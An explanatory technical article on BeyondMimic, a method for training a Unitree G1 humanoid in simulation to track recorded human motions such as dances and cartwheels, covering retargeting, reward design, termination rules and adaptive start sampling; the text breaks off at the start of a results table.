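# How BeyondMimic trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to track many human motions with one setup

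## What it takes for a humanoid robot to copy a human motion

BeyondMimic is a method for training a humanoid robot to copy recorded human motions, including dances, sprints, spin kicks and cartwheels. Training takes place in simulation, and the trained networks run on a physical Unitree G1 without further training. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), a team from the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford University, describe two stages in *BeyondMimic*. They first train trackers, neural networks that keep the robot close to a recorded motion from moment to moment. They then use the trackers to train a diffusion model, a network that generates short stretches of motion and can be used for tasks outside the recordings, such as following a joystick.

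The team posted the BeyondMimic preprint on 11 August 2025 and a heavily revised fourth version on 13 November 2025. *Science Robotics* published the journal article on 26 August 2026, according to Frontier's *BeyondMimic* (2026), an entry in an index of research papers. The August preprint presented jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. In the abstract of the November revision, Liao and colleagues add aerial cartwheels (without hands on the ground), spin kicks and flip kicks, and describe a diffusion model of a different design. A number from the August version may therefore not hold for the November one, or the reverse.

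### From a person's body to the robot's

The G1 is a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Its EDU edition has 29 motor-driven joints, with six in each leg, three at the waist and seven in each arm. *G1 Moves* (2026), Experiential Technologies' white paper on a set of recorded motions for the robot, uses the same 29 joints. The robot measures the angle and speed of each joint, and onboard software estimates how its body as a whole is oriented and moving. A laser scanner can help determine its position. In their tracking experiments of August 2025, Liao and colleagues relied on the robot's own sensors and used no motion-capture cameras to measure its position.

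The robot's 29 motors move its joints, but none of them directly controls the robot's position in the room. When a motor moves the knee, the body may rise, tip over or stay put, depending on where the feet touch the floor and how hard they press on it. Once both feet have left the ground, no joint can change the path of the robot's centre of mass. Playing a person's joint angles back through the motors is therefore not enough, except perhaps for slow arm gestures, because a recording contains positions but not the forces that kept the person upright.

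The recordings come from motion capture. Cameras film a performer, who often wears markers, and software reconstructs the performer's skeleton from the images. The result is essentially a table that lists, for each frame, the position of the hips, the direction they face, and the angle of every joint.

That skeleton still has a person's proportions. Mirza and Singh (2025), in *Imitation learning for legged robot locomotion*, a survey of 35 papers, point out that people and legged robots differ in body shape, in the arrangement of their joints and in how their mass is distributed. Retargeting, the conversion of a recorded motion to a robot with different proportions and joints, deals with shape and joints. A common technique is inverse kinematics. For every frame, a program searches for the joint angles $q$ that bring chosen points on the robot, such as the hands and feet, as near as possible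 to target positions from the recording:

$$\min_q \sum_b w_b \, \| p_b(q) - \hat{p}_b \|^2$$

Here $p_b(q)$ is the position of point $b$ when the joint angles are $q$, $\hat{p}_b$ is its target position after scaling to the robot's size, and the weight $w_b$ sets how much that point counts. The search must keep each joint within its range.

Copying the joint angles directly breaks contacts, although it would be simpler. In a cartwheel, a robot with relatively shorter arms than the performer would hold its hands above the floor when they should carry its weight. OmniRetarget, a retargeting method whose paper won the best-paper award at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, addresses this kind of problem. As IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions* explains, the method preserves the relationships between the body, objects and terrain and does not require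 an exact copy of the pose.

Most of the motions Liao and colleagues used came from LAFAN1, a public motion capture collection from the game company Ubisoft, which Unitree had already retargeted to its own robots. According to Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data*, the retargeting combines inverse kinematics with a mesh of connections between points and keeps joint angles and speeds within limits. Unitree also said that the procedure ignores dynamics and the physical limits of the motors. The retargeted motion therefore fits the robot's shape, but the robot may not be able to perform it. A leap may need a harder push than the legs can deliver, and a pose in which the performer balanced may tip over a robot whose mass is distributed differently. The training has to find movements that stay as close to the recording as physics allows.

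The retargeted LAFAN1 set has 40 references. A reference is one recorded motion in the form the robot must follow. Each lasts several minutes and belongs to a broad category such as walking, running, dancing, jumping, fighting or getting up after a fall. The motions within a category vary a good deal, and one of the dances includes a cartwheel. For the August preprint, the team drew 25 of the 40 at random, with at least one from every category, and added a few short clips from earlier research, including Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration. The 25 references last about three minutes each, or roughly an hour and a quarter in total.

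The later version uses about twice as much training data. *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻* (2026), a report on the journal article from the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), puts it at about 2.5 hours of human motion. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026), gives the same figure.

### Trial and error in a simulator

A neural network called the policy turns the reference into movement. Many times a second, it takes in the robot's state and the matching moment of the reference, and outputs a command for each joint. In BeyondMimic, the command is a joint setpoint, an angle towards which a spring-like motor controller pulls the joint. About three quarters of the papers that Mirza and Singh reviewed use position commands like these, which leave the details of the motors to the robot's own control software.

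Nobody can write down the right commands in advance, because the same command has different effects depending on which foot carries the weight and how the body is already moving. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error. Each attempt, called an episode, starts with the simulator placing a model of the robot in a pose from the reference. The policy outputs its commands, the simulator computes the contact forces and the resulting movement over a small time step, and a formula calculates a reward, which is higher the closer the robot's body is to the reference. This cycle repeats until the robot falls, strays too far from the reference or reaches a time limit. At first the commands are close to random and most episodes end almost at once.

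Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to increase the reward that the policy collects over a whole episode, on average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones. Summing the rewards matters because an action can affect later rewards. Before a jump, for example, the robot has to bend its knees and shift its weight in just the right way. Small differences in these movements barely change the reward at that instant, but they determine whether the robot gets any reward half a second later, when it should be in the air.

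The sum creates a difficulty of its own: after a good episode, it is unclear which of several hundred commands deserve the credit. Actor-critic methods, the family to which BeyondMimic's training belongs, handle this with a second network. The critic estimates how much reward the policy can expect from a given state onwards. If a command leads to more than the critic's estimate, training makes that command more likely in similar states; if it leads to less, training makes it less likely. Written as a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters is

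$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to command $a$ in state $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the surplus over the critic's estimate. Liao and colleagues supply the critic with more information than the policy gets, namely the exact pose of every part of the body relative to one chosen part, usually the torso or pelvis. They can do so because the critic is only needed during training, when the simulator has exact values for everything. Only the policy goes onto the robot.

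This kind of learning involves a huge number of falls, so many simulated copies of the robot train at once. Experiential Technologies, for example, trained G1 policies in 8,192 parallel environments.

The weakness of trial and error is that it fits a policy to the simulator, including the simulator's errors. Liao and colleagues contrast simulated characters, which have idealized dynamics, unlimited actuation and perfect observations, with real humanoids, which have none of these. A real motor has a maximum torque and may reach it in the middle of a jump, while a simulated one may deliver any torque the controller commands. The robot must also estimate its body's speed, which the simulator provides exactly, and the estimate drifts. Small errors also compound. If a foot touches down slightly early, the body tilts, and the policy must act in a state it seldom encountered in training, where its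 next command is likely to be worse.

A standard remedy is domain randomization, which varies physical properties of the simulation, such as friction, during training so that the policy tolerates errors in them. But a policy that must cope with almost any floor or robot body tends to move cautiously. Liao and colleagues list excessive randomization among the faults of earlier trackers, along with jitter and poor motion quality.

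In Mirza and Singh's survey, 8 of the 35 papers report results only from simulation, and another 8 took a robot outdoors. Four-legged robots appear in 24 papers, and two-legged and humanoid robots in 9. The survey attributes the difference partly to stability, since a robot with more feet on the ground tolerates larger control errors.

### DeepMimic and what it left open

The idea of rewarding a simulated body for matching a recorded clip comes from computer animation. Xue Bin Peng, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Michiel van de Panne published it in 2018 as DeepMimic. At each instant, DeepMimic compares the simulated character with the recording and computes a score of the general form $\exp(-k e^2)$, where $e$ is the error and $k$ sets how strict the comparison is. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows.

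The older approach was to write a reward for each task by hand. For walking, a designer might reward forward speed and an upright trunk, penalize wasted energy, then look at the resulting gait and adjust the reward. Such rewards specify what the robot should achieve but not how it should look while doing it. NetEase (网易) lists typical results of hand-designed methods: robots that step continually, keep their knees bent and land heavily. Using a recording as the target removes much of this design work because the data already contains the performer's timing and posture.

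DeepMimic ran only in simulation, so its characters did not have to deal with weak motors or drifting estimates. Robotics researchers gradually applied the idea to real robots. According to Liao and colleagues, the earlier robot policies learned from a few similar references and performed one task in one style, such as goalkeeping with a four-legged robot. Later projects reproduced short, difficult human clips on full humanoids, but needed tuning for each motion. Other projects trained one policy on many motions. *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot*, by Klipfel, Sontakke and colleagues, did this for walking, turning, pacing, jumping, sitting and lying down on four legs. Liao and colleagues report that such policies on humanoids mostly handled slow movements or lost quality.

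According to the BeyondMimic paper, by August 2025 nobody had shown a real humanoid tracking many different motions with both high quality and highly dynamic skills. That assessment of competing work depends on what counts as high quality. The underlying practical problem, tuning time, is clearer. If every new motion takes days of adjusting rewards and randomization, a library of several hundred motions is impractical, however good each result may be.

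### One setup, many policies

BeyondMimic keeps DeepMimic's principle but uses the same training setup for every motion, so only the reference changes when training a new one. The August preprint describes this setup as a unified MDP and a single set of hyperparameters. An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally defines a learning problem by its possible states and actions, how actions change the state, and the reward. Here, the shared MDP covers the policy's inputs and outputs, the reward, the conditions that end an episode, and which physical properties vary during training. Hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses before training, such as how far a single update may change the network.

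In the August version of BeyondMimic, each recording gets its own training run, which produces its own policy, so "one setup" does not mean one network for all motions. The paper reports the length of training separately for each recording, and it describes training tracking controllers "for each motion skill" to prepare material for the diffusion model. *KungfuBot2*, a competing tracker from September 2025, likewise describes BeyondMimic as a method for "high-fidelity tracking of single motions", with a unified model distilled from the results. Training one policy per recording is not unusual. Experiential Technologies, for example, trained 60 policies for the 60 clips in its collection.

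A policy trained on a single recording can still cover many movements. A three-minute dance may contain steps, spins and a cartwheel, and one policy has to perform them all in the order and at the tempo of the recording. The policy can only follow that recording, so the robot needs a different policy to sprint after the dance.

The shared settings save design work on each new motion but not computing time, because each motion still needs its own full training run. They also make the results more convincing. When each motion is tuned separately, a success may be due as much to the patience of the person tuning as to the method. Liao and colleagues could do much less of this tuning, since they drew their 25 long references at random and trained them all with the same hyperparameters.

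The setup does vary slightly. The August text allows leaving out the policy's inputs for position and linear speed where the robot cannot estimate them reliably, and adding a reward for staying at the right place in the room. For motions with a lot of ground contact, such as getting up from the floor, the team either corrected the robot's position with the laser scanner or dropped the inputs that depend on state estimation. These choices depend on the type of situation and involve far less than retuning every motion, but the inputs were not identical in every trial on the robot.

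It is less clear whether the revised paper still trains one policy per recording. The abstract of the November version describes agile behaviours "with a single setup and shared hyperparameters", which could apply to separate policies or a shared one. 网易 reports that different references share the same tracking formulation, rewards, inputs, outputs and hyperparameters, and places BeyondMimic between a single policy for many skills and individually tuned specialists. It also says that some references longer than three minutes were trained together with many other skills. This could mean that several recordings now share a policy, or only that a long recording contains many skills, which was already true in August.

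BeyondMimic's one network for many motions is the second-stage diffusion model, which is distilled from the separate trackers. In the August version, this model was trained only on walking motions, so that version's cartwheels and sprints came from individual trackers.

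## A three-minute dance: what the robot is asked to follow and how it is scored

One of the individual trackers from August learned dance1_subject1, a dance from the retargeted LAFAN1 set that lasts about three minutes and includes a cartwheel. The recording has 30 frames per second, so roughly 5,400 frames. The policy issues commands 50 times a second, or about 9,000 over the dance.

The reward compares where the parts of the body are and how they move, rather than joint angles, so each recording first goes through forward kinematics. Starting at the pelvis, a program applies one joint angle after another to work out where the thigh, shin and foot are. The team's released training code, HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, includes a script for this. For every frame, it calculates each body part's pose (position and orientation) and its linear and rotational velocities.

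Many of the robot's parts sit so close together that tracking all of them would add little. *∇Mimic* (2026), a later tracker that reuses BeyondMimic's reward, scores 14 bodies. unitree_rl_lab, a training package for Unitree robots, has tracking settings that closely match BeyondMimic's. A Japanese guide to the package, *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*, also lists 14 bodies: the pelvis, the torso, and a hip, knee, ankle, shoulder, elbow and wrist on each side.

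### Targets that move with the robot

Over three minutes, the robot will not stay exactly where the recording puts it. A foot slip or a push to the side can leave it half a metre from the performer's position for the rest of the dance. If the targets were fixed in the room, all 14 bodies would then miss them by that distance, and the robot could recover its score only by lunging back, which is not part of the dance.

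Liao and colleagues therefore choose an anchor body, typically the torso or pelvis, and place the targets for all other bodies relative to it. Write $a$ for the anchor and $m$ for anything taken from the recorded motion. The target position and orientation of body $b$ are then

$$\hat{p}_b = p_\Delta + R_\Delta\,(p_{b,m} - p_{a,m}), \qquad \hat{R}_b = R_\Delta R_{b,m}$$

$$p_\Delta = (x_a,\; y_a,\; z_{a,m}), \qquad R_\Delta = R_z\big(\mathrm{yaw}(R_a R_{a,m}^\top)\big)$$

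The horizontal coordinates in $p_\Delta$ come from the robot and the height comes from the recording. $R_\Delta$ is a rotation about the vertical axis by the difference between the robot's heading and the performer's. (The August preprint has a more compact formula which, read literally, would also cancel the reference torso's own rotation, so that even a robot with no drift would get wrong targets. The version here follows the paper's description in words: keep the height, align the heading, shift the reference under the robot.)

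Suppose that at some moment the reference torso is at (2.00, 1.00, 0.80), in metres, and faces along the first axis. The left wrist is 0.40 m in front of it, 0.30 m to its left and 0.20 m above it, at (2.40, 1.30, 1.00). The robot has drifted 0.5 m to the left and turned 20 degrees to the left, and its knees are bent a little too far, so its torso is at (2.00, 1.50, 0.77). Turning the wrist's offset by 20 degrees changes its horizontal part from (0.40, 0.30) to (0.27, 0.42). The new target for the wrist is

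$$(2.00 + 0.27,\;\; 1.50 + 0.42,\;\; 0.80 + 0.20) = (2.27,\; 1.92,\; 1.00)$$

The fixed target is 0.63 m from this point. With fixed targets, a robot that held its arm exactly as the performer did, relative to its own body, would have a wrist error of more than half a metre. With the anchored target, the only error is 3 cm in height, because the robot's whole body is 3 cm too low.

The transform shifts the targets horizontally and turns them, because on a flat floor a dance works equally well half a metre to the left or facing another wall. It does not change their height or lean, because gravity and the floor do not move with the robot. A torso that is too low or tilts too far is a real error and may be the beginning of a fall.

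The anchor body keeps its original target from the recording, so its error still includes the drift of 0.5 m and 20 degrees. The target velocities also stay as recorded, relative to the room. A robot that has turned 20 degrees and walks straight ahead therefore moves in a slightly wrong direction and loses some reward.

### One snapshot as input

Fifty times a second, the policy receives a single list of numbers. For a G1 with 29 joints, the August description adds up as follows:

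| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities in the reference at this moment | 58 |
| Anchor error (3 for position, 6 for orientation) | 9 |
| The robot's own linear and angular velocity | 6 |
| Measured joint positions and velocities | 58 |
| The policy's previous action | 29 |
| Total | 160 |

The reference joint angles show the policy which moment of the dance it is at. Liao and colleagues stress that the policy is not meant to reproduce these angles directly, and it has to learn in training which commands work at each moment. A counter running from 0 to 180 seconds could also mark the time, but it would not describe the pose, as the joint angles and speeds do.

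A single frame of the reference motion doesn't show what comes next. This matters little when the policy tracks one recording, because the same pose at the same speed nearly always leads to the same next step and the network can memorize the sequence. It becomes a handicap when one policy has to follow thousands of clips. *PHUMA* (2025), which presents a large set of humanoid motions, includes a reimplementation of BeyondMimic trained on that set. The policy completed 47% of the test motions in the training simulator when given only the current frame of the reference, and 79% when also given 20 frames spread over the next 1.9 seconds.

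The position part of the anchor error measures how far the robot has drifted. The orientation part, combined with the known pose of the reference, gives the torso's tilt, which the policy needs for balance. The six orientation numbers are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, which determine the third. Unlike an angle, this form does not jump from 359 degrees back to 0. When the robot cannot estimate the position error and linear velocity reliably, the team drops both, which leaves 154 numbers in the list.

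The only past information the policy receives is its previous action. It needs this input because one of the penalties depends on how much the new action differs from the previous one. The policy has no camera or contact sensor data, so it has to infer from the joints and the body's motion whether a foot is on the floor.

Each policy output is a joint setpoint, which the motor controller turns into torque. The critic also receives the pose of every body relative to the anchor. The policy could work out a hand's position from the waist and arm joints, but it would have to learn a long chain of rotations. The score depends on these positions, so receiving them directly helps the critic predict the score, and better predictions give the policy clearer feedback.

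### The score for one fiftieth of a second

The reward has four tracking terms, for position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. For each of them, the simulator takes the error of every tracked body, squares it and averages the squares over the bodies:

$$\bar{e}_\chi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} \| \mathbf{e}_{\chi,b} \|^2, \qquad r_\chi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar{e}_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right)$$

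Here $N$ is the number of tracked bodies and $\chi$ stands for one of the four quantities. The orientation error is the angle a body would have to turn to match its target. The constant $\sigma_\chi$ is the error at which the score falls to about 0.37.

For position, $\sigma = 0.3$ m. If every body is 0.1 m from its target, the average squared error is 0.01 m² and the score is $\exp(-0.01/0.09)$, or about 0.89. If every body is 0.3 m off, the score is $\exp(-1)$, about 0.37. At 0.6 m it is below 0.02. The score drops little over the first few centimetres of error, then a lot over the next twenty or so. Beyond half a metre it is already close to zero, so larger errors barely lower it.

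That last property is why fixed targets are so harmful. A drift of 0.5 m alone would push the position score down to 0.06. For a robot in the right spot, having one wrist 0.3 m out of place lowers the score by 0.07. For the drifted robot with fixed targets, the same wrist error at right angles to the drift would lower it by only 0.004, so training would barely reward correcting the arm.

The August text gives no values for $\sigma$ or the weights. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, a later tracker from Qiayuan Liao, who co-led BeyondMimic, restate most of them, and the unitree_rl_lab guide has the same numbers:

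| Term | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the bodies | 0.3 m | 1.0 |
| Orientation of the bodies | 0.4 rad (23°) | 1.0 |
| Linear velocity of the bodies | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 |
| Angular velocity of the bodies | 3.14 rad/s (half a turn per second) | 1.0 |
| Position of the anchor in the room | 0.3 m | 0.5 |
| Orientation of the anchor | 0.4 rad | 0.5 |
| Joints beyond their limits, per radian | – | −10 |
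| Squared change in action | – | −0.1 |
| Unwanted contact, per body | – | −0.1 |

Only the two anchor terms, which the August text calls optional, reward the robot for returning to its place. For the robot that has drifted 0.5 m and turned 20 degrees, the position term yields 0.03 out of 0.5 and the orientation term 0.23 out of 0.5. The robot loses about 0.74 of a possible 5, enough to make a gradual return worthwhile but not enough to justify disrupting the dance. A metre away, the position term is practically zero and hardly changes with distance, so it no longer draws the robot back.

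Suppose the same robot tracks the dance fairly well apart from the drift, with average errors of 0.1 m, 0.2 rad, 0.4 m/s and 1.5 rad/s. The four main terms are then 0.89, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.80. Adding the anchor's 0.26 and subtracting a small penalty for changes in action gives a total of about 3.56. Training also multiplies every term by the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds, so *∇Mimic* gives the highest tracking reward for one step as 0.1. This robot would get 0.071.

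Because the position error is averaged over the bodies, the score can stay high when one body is far off target. If 13 bodies are exactly on target and one wrist is 0.6 m away, the position score is still 0.75. A robot could let one arm hang through a whole passage and lose only a quarter of the position score, plus some of the orientation and velocity scores. The rules for ending an episode help prevent this.

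### Three penalties

Liao and colleagues use only three deductions because each additional one may pull the policy away from the motion. The joint-limit penalty applies only when a joint leaves its permitted range, which has a small safety margin. Exceeding that range by 0.05 rad (3 degrees) lowers the reward by 0.5, the maximum value of the anchor position term. The penalty's exact weight seems to matter little. Liao and colleagues lowered it from 10 to 2 for SuperMimic, and *PHUMA* used 100. Both obtained working trackers, although they changed other things too.

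The smoothness penalty squares the change in each joint's action from one step to the next, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by 0.1. If all 29 action values change by 0.1, the penalty is 0.03. If they all change by 1, it is 2.9, more than half the maximum reward. The policy can therefore still change its commands quickly when the robot pushes off for a jump, but it would receive very little reward if it flipped them back and forth 50 times a second. Such jitter may do no harm in simulation, but on a real robot it heats up the motors and shakes the body.

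The third penalty, on self-collision, discourages a trick the policy could otherwise learn in training. During training, the policy adds random variation to its commands so that it tries new movements. This makes the limbs tremble, which lowers the velocity scores. In the SuperMimic paper, Liao and colleagues explain that where the reference brings two body parts close together without touching, such as a hand beside a thigh, the policy can raise its score by pressing them against each other to steady both. The robot would then learn to clamp its hand to its leg, even though this helps only in training. SuperMimic trains its policy without the random variation, so the trick gains nothing there and the penalty could be dropped.

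In the August text, BeyondMimic's contact penalty counts the end effectors (hands and feet) on which the force of self-contact exceeds a threshold. The penalty in the unitree_rl_lab guide instead counts contacts above 1 newton on any body except the ankles and wrists, so it applies to a knee on the floor but not to a hand that carries weight in a cartwheel. Unitree_rl_lab also adds very small penalties on joint acceleration and torque, which BeyondMimic does not use.

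### When an attempt ends

Liao and colleagues detect when the robot has fallen or lost the motion by comparing the anchor's height and tilt, and the end effectors' heights, with the reference. In the unitree_rl_lab guide, the height limit is 0.25 m for the torso and for each wrist and ankle. An attempt therefore ends if an arm hangs down while the performer reaches up, even though this error would lower the average score only moderately.

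The tilt limit is 0.8, but the sources define it differently. In the guide, it is an angle in radians, about 45 degrees. In the SuperMimic paper, Liao and colleagues define it using the vertical component of the gravity direction, measured in the body's frame. This component is −1 when the body is upright, 0 when it is on its side and +1 when it is upside down. The episode ends when the robot's value differs from the reference's by more than 0.8, so if the reference is upright, the robot would have to tip by about 78 degrees. The second definition is more likely for BeyondMimic, because the same researcher worked on both BeyondMimic and SuperMimic and lists the changes between them without mentioning a change to the tilt limit.

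All of these limits are relative to the recording. A fixed rule that ended an episode whenever the pelvis dropped below 0.35 m would make it impossible to train on the LAFAN1 recordings in which the performer lies on the floor and gets up. A rule against the torso being upside down would be just as wrong for a cartwheel, where a robot that stays upright midway through should fail the check, and does. No rule limits horizontal drift, so a robot can finish the dance two metres from where it should be.

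Ending an episode is also a heavy punishment, although no term in the reward says so. All the tracking terms are positive, and a robot whose episode has ended collects nothing more. *PHUMA* lists a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 for its version of BeyondMimic, under which perfect tracking from now on is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.1 = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

A recovery step that ruined the pose completely for half a second would lose the robot at most 2.5 in reward, and it would keep most of the rest. Staying up therefore earns more reward than precision whenever the two conflict. If the reward were made only of penalties, the policy might instead do best by falling as soon as possible. Because of the discount, a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps, or 1.4 seconds, which is long enough to connect the crouch before a jump with the landing after it.

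Each episode starts with the robot in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed, with small random changes to both. An episode can start at any point in the dance, but is more likely to start where the robot often fails.

### The learning algorithm

HybridRobotics trains the policies in the simulator Isaac Lab with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. PPO alternates between collecting practice and improving the network. The improvement uses each batch of practice several times over, which saves simulation but carries a risk: after a few updates, the network no longer behaves like the one that produced the data, and the estimates of which actions were good lose their validity. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from one batch by changing the probability of an action:

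$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

$A$ is again the surplus over the critic's estimate, and $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the robot took it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that *PHUMA* lists, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective. Suppose that in one simulated copy the robot happens to swing its arm a little wider before the cartwheel and lands better. PPO then makes the wider swing somewhat more likely, but the network cannot reorganize the whole movement around one lucky attempt. It first has to collect new practice to test whether the wider swing helps again.

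In *PHUMA*'s version, 8,192 simulated robots each take 24 steps between updates, which is less than half a second per robot but more than an hour of practice in total. Half a second is seldom long enough to show whether a movement ended well, so training relies on the critic's estimate of what follows.

BeyondMimic's targets and score evidently do not depend on PPO, since other training methods work with them too. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) keeps most of BeyondMimic's tracking setup but trains with FastSAC and FastTD3, which store past practice and keep learning from it. Both did as well as PPO or better, and a policy trained with FastSAC performed a dance of more than two minutes on a real G1. *SuperMimic* and *∇Mimic* also keep the BeyondMimic reward, with small changes, but train in quite different ways.

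### Why the same terms fit a dance and a sprint

HybridRobotics promises that its code can train any motion in LAFAN1 "without tuning any parameters".

This works because nothing in the reward describes a particular kind of movement. In the SuperMimic paper, Liao and colleagues also train the robot to walk at a commanded speed and direction, without a recording to score it against. The reward for that task has separate penalties for leaning sideways and for rolling or pitching the torso, and the episode ends when the pelvis drops below 0.35 m. All three make sense for walking, but any of them would interfere with a cartwheel or a roll on the floor. In motion tracking, the recording determines how far the torso should lean.

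Measuring errors in space also gives each joint about the right importance. A 5-degree error at the hip moves the foot of a 0.6 m leg by about 5 cm, while the same error at the wrist moves the hand by less than 1 cm. A reward based on joint angles would penalize both errors equally unless someone chose a weight for each joint, and the right weights might differ between a dance and a crawl.

The four terms also change in importance with the motion, although their weights stay fixed. When the performer moves slowly, the velocity scores stay close to 1 even if the robot doesn't move. A robot that stands still while the reference turns at 1 rad/s loses only a tenth of the angular velocity term, so almost all of the difference in reward comes from position and orientation. In a fast spin, a robot that turns too slowly loses most of the angular velocity term. Heading errors also matter more at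 higher speeds. A robot that faces 20 degrees away from the reference heading, and moves in the direction it faces, scores 0.89 for linear velocity when walking at 1 m/s but only 0.34 when running at 3 m/s. A drawback of keeping the values of $\sigma$ fixed is that a position error of 10 cm scores 0.89 in every motion, which is adequate for a sprint but rather lenient when the robot has to balance on one foot.

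Motions with objects are a harder test of the setup. *OmniRetarget* (2025) used BeyondMimic's weights and training settings unchanged for carrying boxes and climbing onto platforms. It added a term for the object's position and motion, with the same settings as for the body, and the policies ran on the real robot without tuning. The test is not entirely independent, because C. Karen Liu co-wrote both papers.

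*OmniRetarget* also says that such a short reward requires a clean reference motion. If the retargeting leaves a foot floating above the floor, the robot is rewarded for floating too, and no other term corrects it. Earlier trackers often added rewards for foot contact or penalties for slipping to make up for such faults. Without them, the faults have to be dealt with when preparing the data. For SuperMimic, Liao and colleagues started from 142,220 clips and removed 12,553 because their names suggested stairs, chairs or other things that the flat simulated floor lacks. They then removed another 153 in which the robot stood on nothing or its legs passed through the ground.

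## The cartwheel inside the dance: training more on the hard seconds

The cartwheel is far harder for the robot than most of the three-minute dance, and a robot that falls during it cannot finish the dance. If every practice attempt began at the first frame, the robot would have to get through everything before the cartwheel to try it. DeepMimic avoided this by starting attempts at moments sampled along the recording, as Mirza and Singh explain. Many later trackers chose these moments uniformly, so an attempt was equally likely to start anywhere.

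When attempts start at uniformly random points in a dance, the robots get little practice at a cartwheel. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Assisted exploration of difficult transitions in humanoid motion tracking*, trained BeyondMimic as a baseline with 4,096 simulated robots and attempts of at most ten seconds. Together, these robots collect about 33 minutes of practice between network updates. If that practice were spread evenly over a three-minute dance, a two-second cartwheel would get about 22 seconds. It actually gets less, because an attempt that fails during the cartwheel ends there, while an attempt during the easy steps usually runs for the full ten seconds.

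Some of that practice isn't very useful. When an attempt starts halfway through the cartwheel, the robot is already upside down and moving at the recorded speed, so it can't practise the push-off. The robot may be off balance by the time it reaches the cartwheel if the attempt starts eight seconds earlier. It needs many starts in the second or two before the cartwheel, when it can still correct its approach.

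Average training results can hide the problem. Suppose the robot fails 60% of the time at one particular second and never anywhere else. With uniform starts, only about one in 18 ten-second attempts passes through that second, so about 3% of attempts fail. But a complete performance always includes that second, so it fails 60% of the time.

The same imbalance can arise between recordings. Klipfel and colleagues had 701 motions for their four-legged robot, including 200 of pacing but only 10 of jumping. When they sampled the difficult motions more often, the policy failed on fewer motions, although its average reward during training was slightly lower because it faced harder problems.

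### From failures to starting points

BeyondMimic's adaptive sampling divides the possible starting moments into bins of one second, or about 180 for the dance. For each bin $s$, it divides the number of failures $F_s$ by the number of attempts $N_s$. This rate jumps around from one update to the next, so the sampler smooths it with an exponential moving average, which in its usual form is

$$\bar r_s \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar r_s + \beta\,\frac{F_s}{N_s}$$

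With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a single unlucky batch can move the smoothed rate by at most 0.1.

The second in which the robot falls is often not the one in which it made the mistake. A robot that lands badly from a cartwheel may have put its hands down in the wrong place a second earlier. The sampler therefore passes part of each failure rate back to the seconds before it. With a decay $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a window of $K$ bins, each bin gets a score made up of its own rate and shrinking fractions of the rates that follow:

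$$c_s = \bar r_s + \alpha\,\bar r_{s+1} + \alpha^2\,\bar r_{s+2} + \dots + \alpha^{K-1}\,\bar r_{s+K-1}$$

Dividing each score by the total over all $S$ bins gives probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_s = \frac{c_s}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_S}$$ (The August preprint calls the decay $\gamma$ in its text and $\alpha$ in its formula. It also defines $F_s$ as the failures of episodes that start in bin $s$, but passing blame backwards only makes sense if the sampler records a failure where it happens.)

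The last step mixes in a uniform share $\lambda$:

$$p'_s = \frac{\lambda}{S} + (1-\lambda)\,p_s$$

Without this share, a bin with no recent failures nearby would get no starts. Because the same network has to perform the whole dance, changes that improve the cartwheel could gradually spoil a step the robot no longer practises.

In an example with five bins, the robot fails 60% of the time in the fourth bin and never in the others. The decay is 0.8, the window covers three bins, and the uniform share is 10%.

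| Bin | Failure rate | Score | Before mixing | Start probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.384 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

More than half of all attempts now start in the two seconds before the failure, even though the robot never fails during those seconds. The fifth bin gets only its uniform share because it comes after the fourth, so nothing the robot does there can cause a fall in the fourth.

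In the full dance, with the same settings and a single failing second, that second would get about 37% of the starts, compared with 0.6% under uniform sampling. Early in training, the robot fails almost everywhere, so the failure rates are similar and sampling is close to uniform. As the robot stops failing in the easy seconds, more of the starts go to the hard ones. Because the formula divides by the total, only the relative sizes of the rates matter. If only one bin still fails, it gets the same share of starts whether its failure rate is 1% or 60%.

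### Training with and without the sampler

For the August preprint, Liao and colleagues trained policies for five recordings, both with adaptive sampling and with uniform starts. They counted how many training iterations each policy needed before it could complete the whole motion in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training.

| Recording | Uniform starts | Adaptive sampling |
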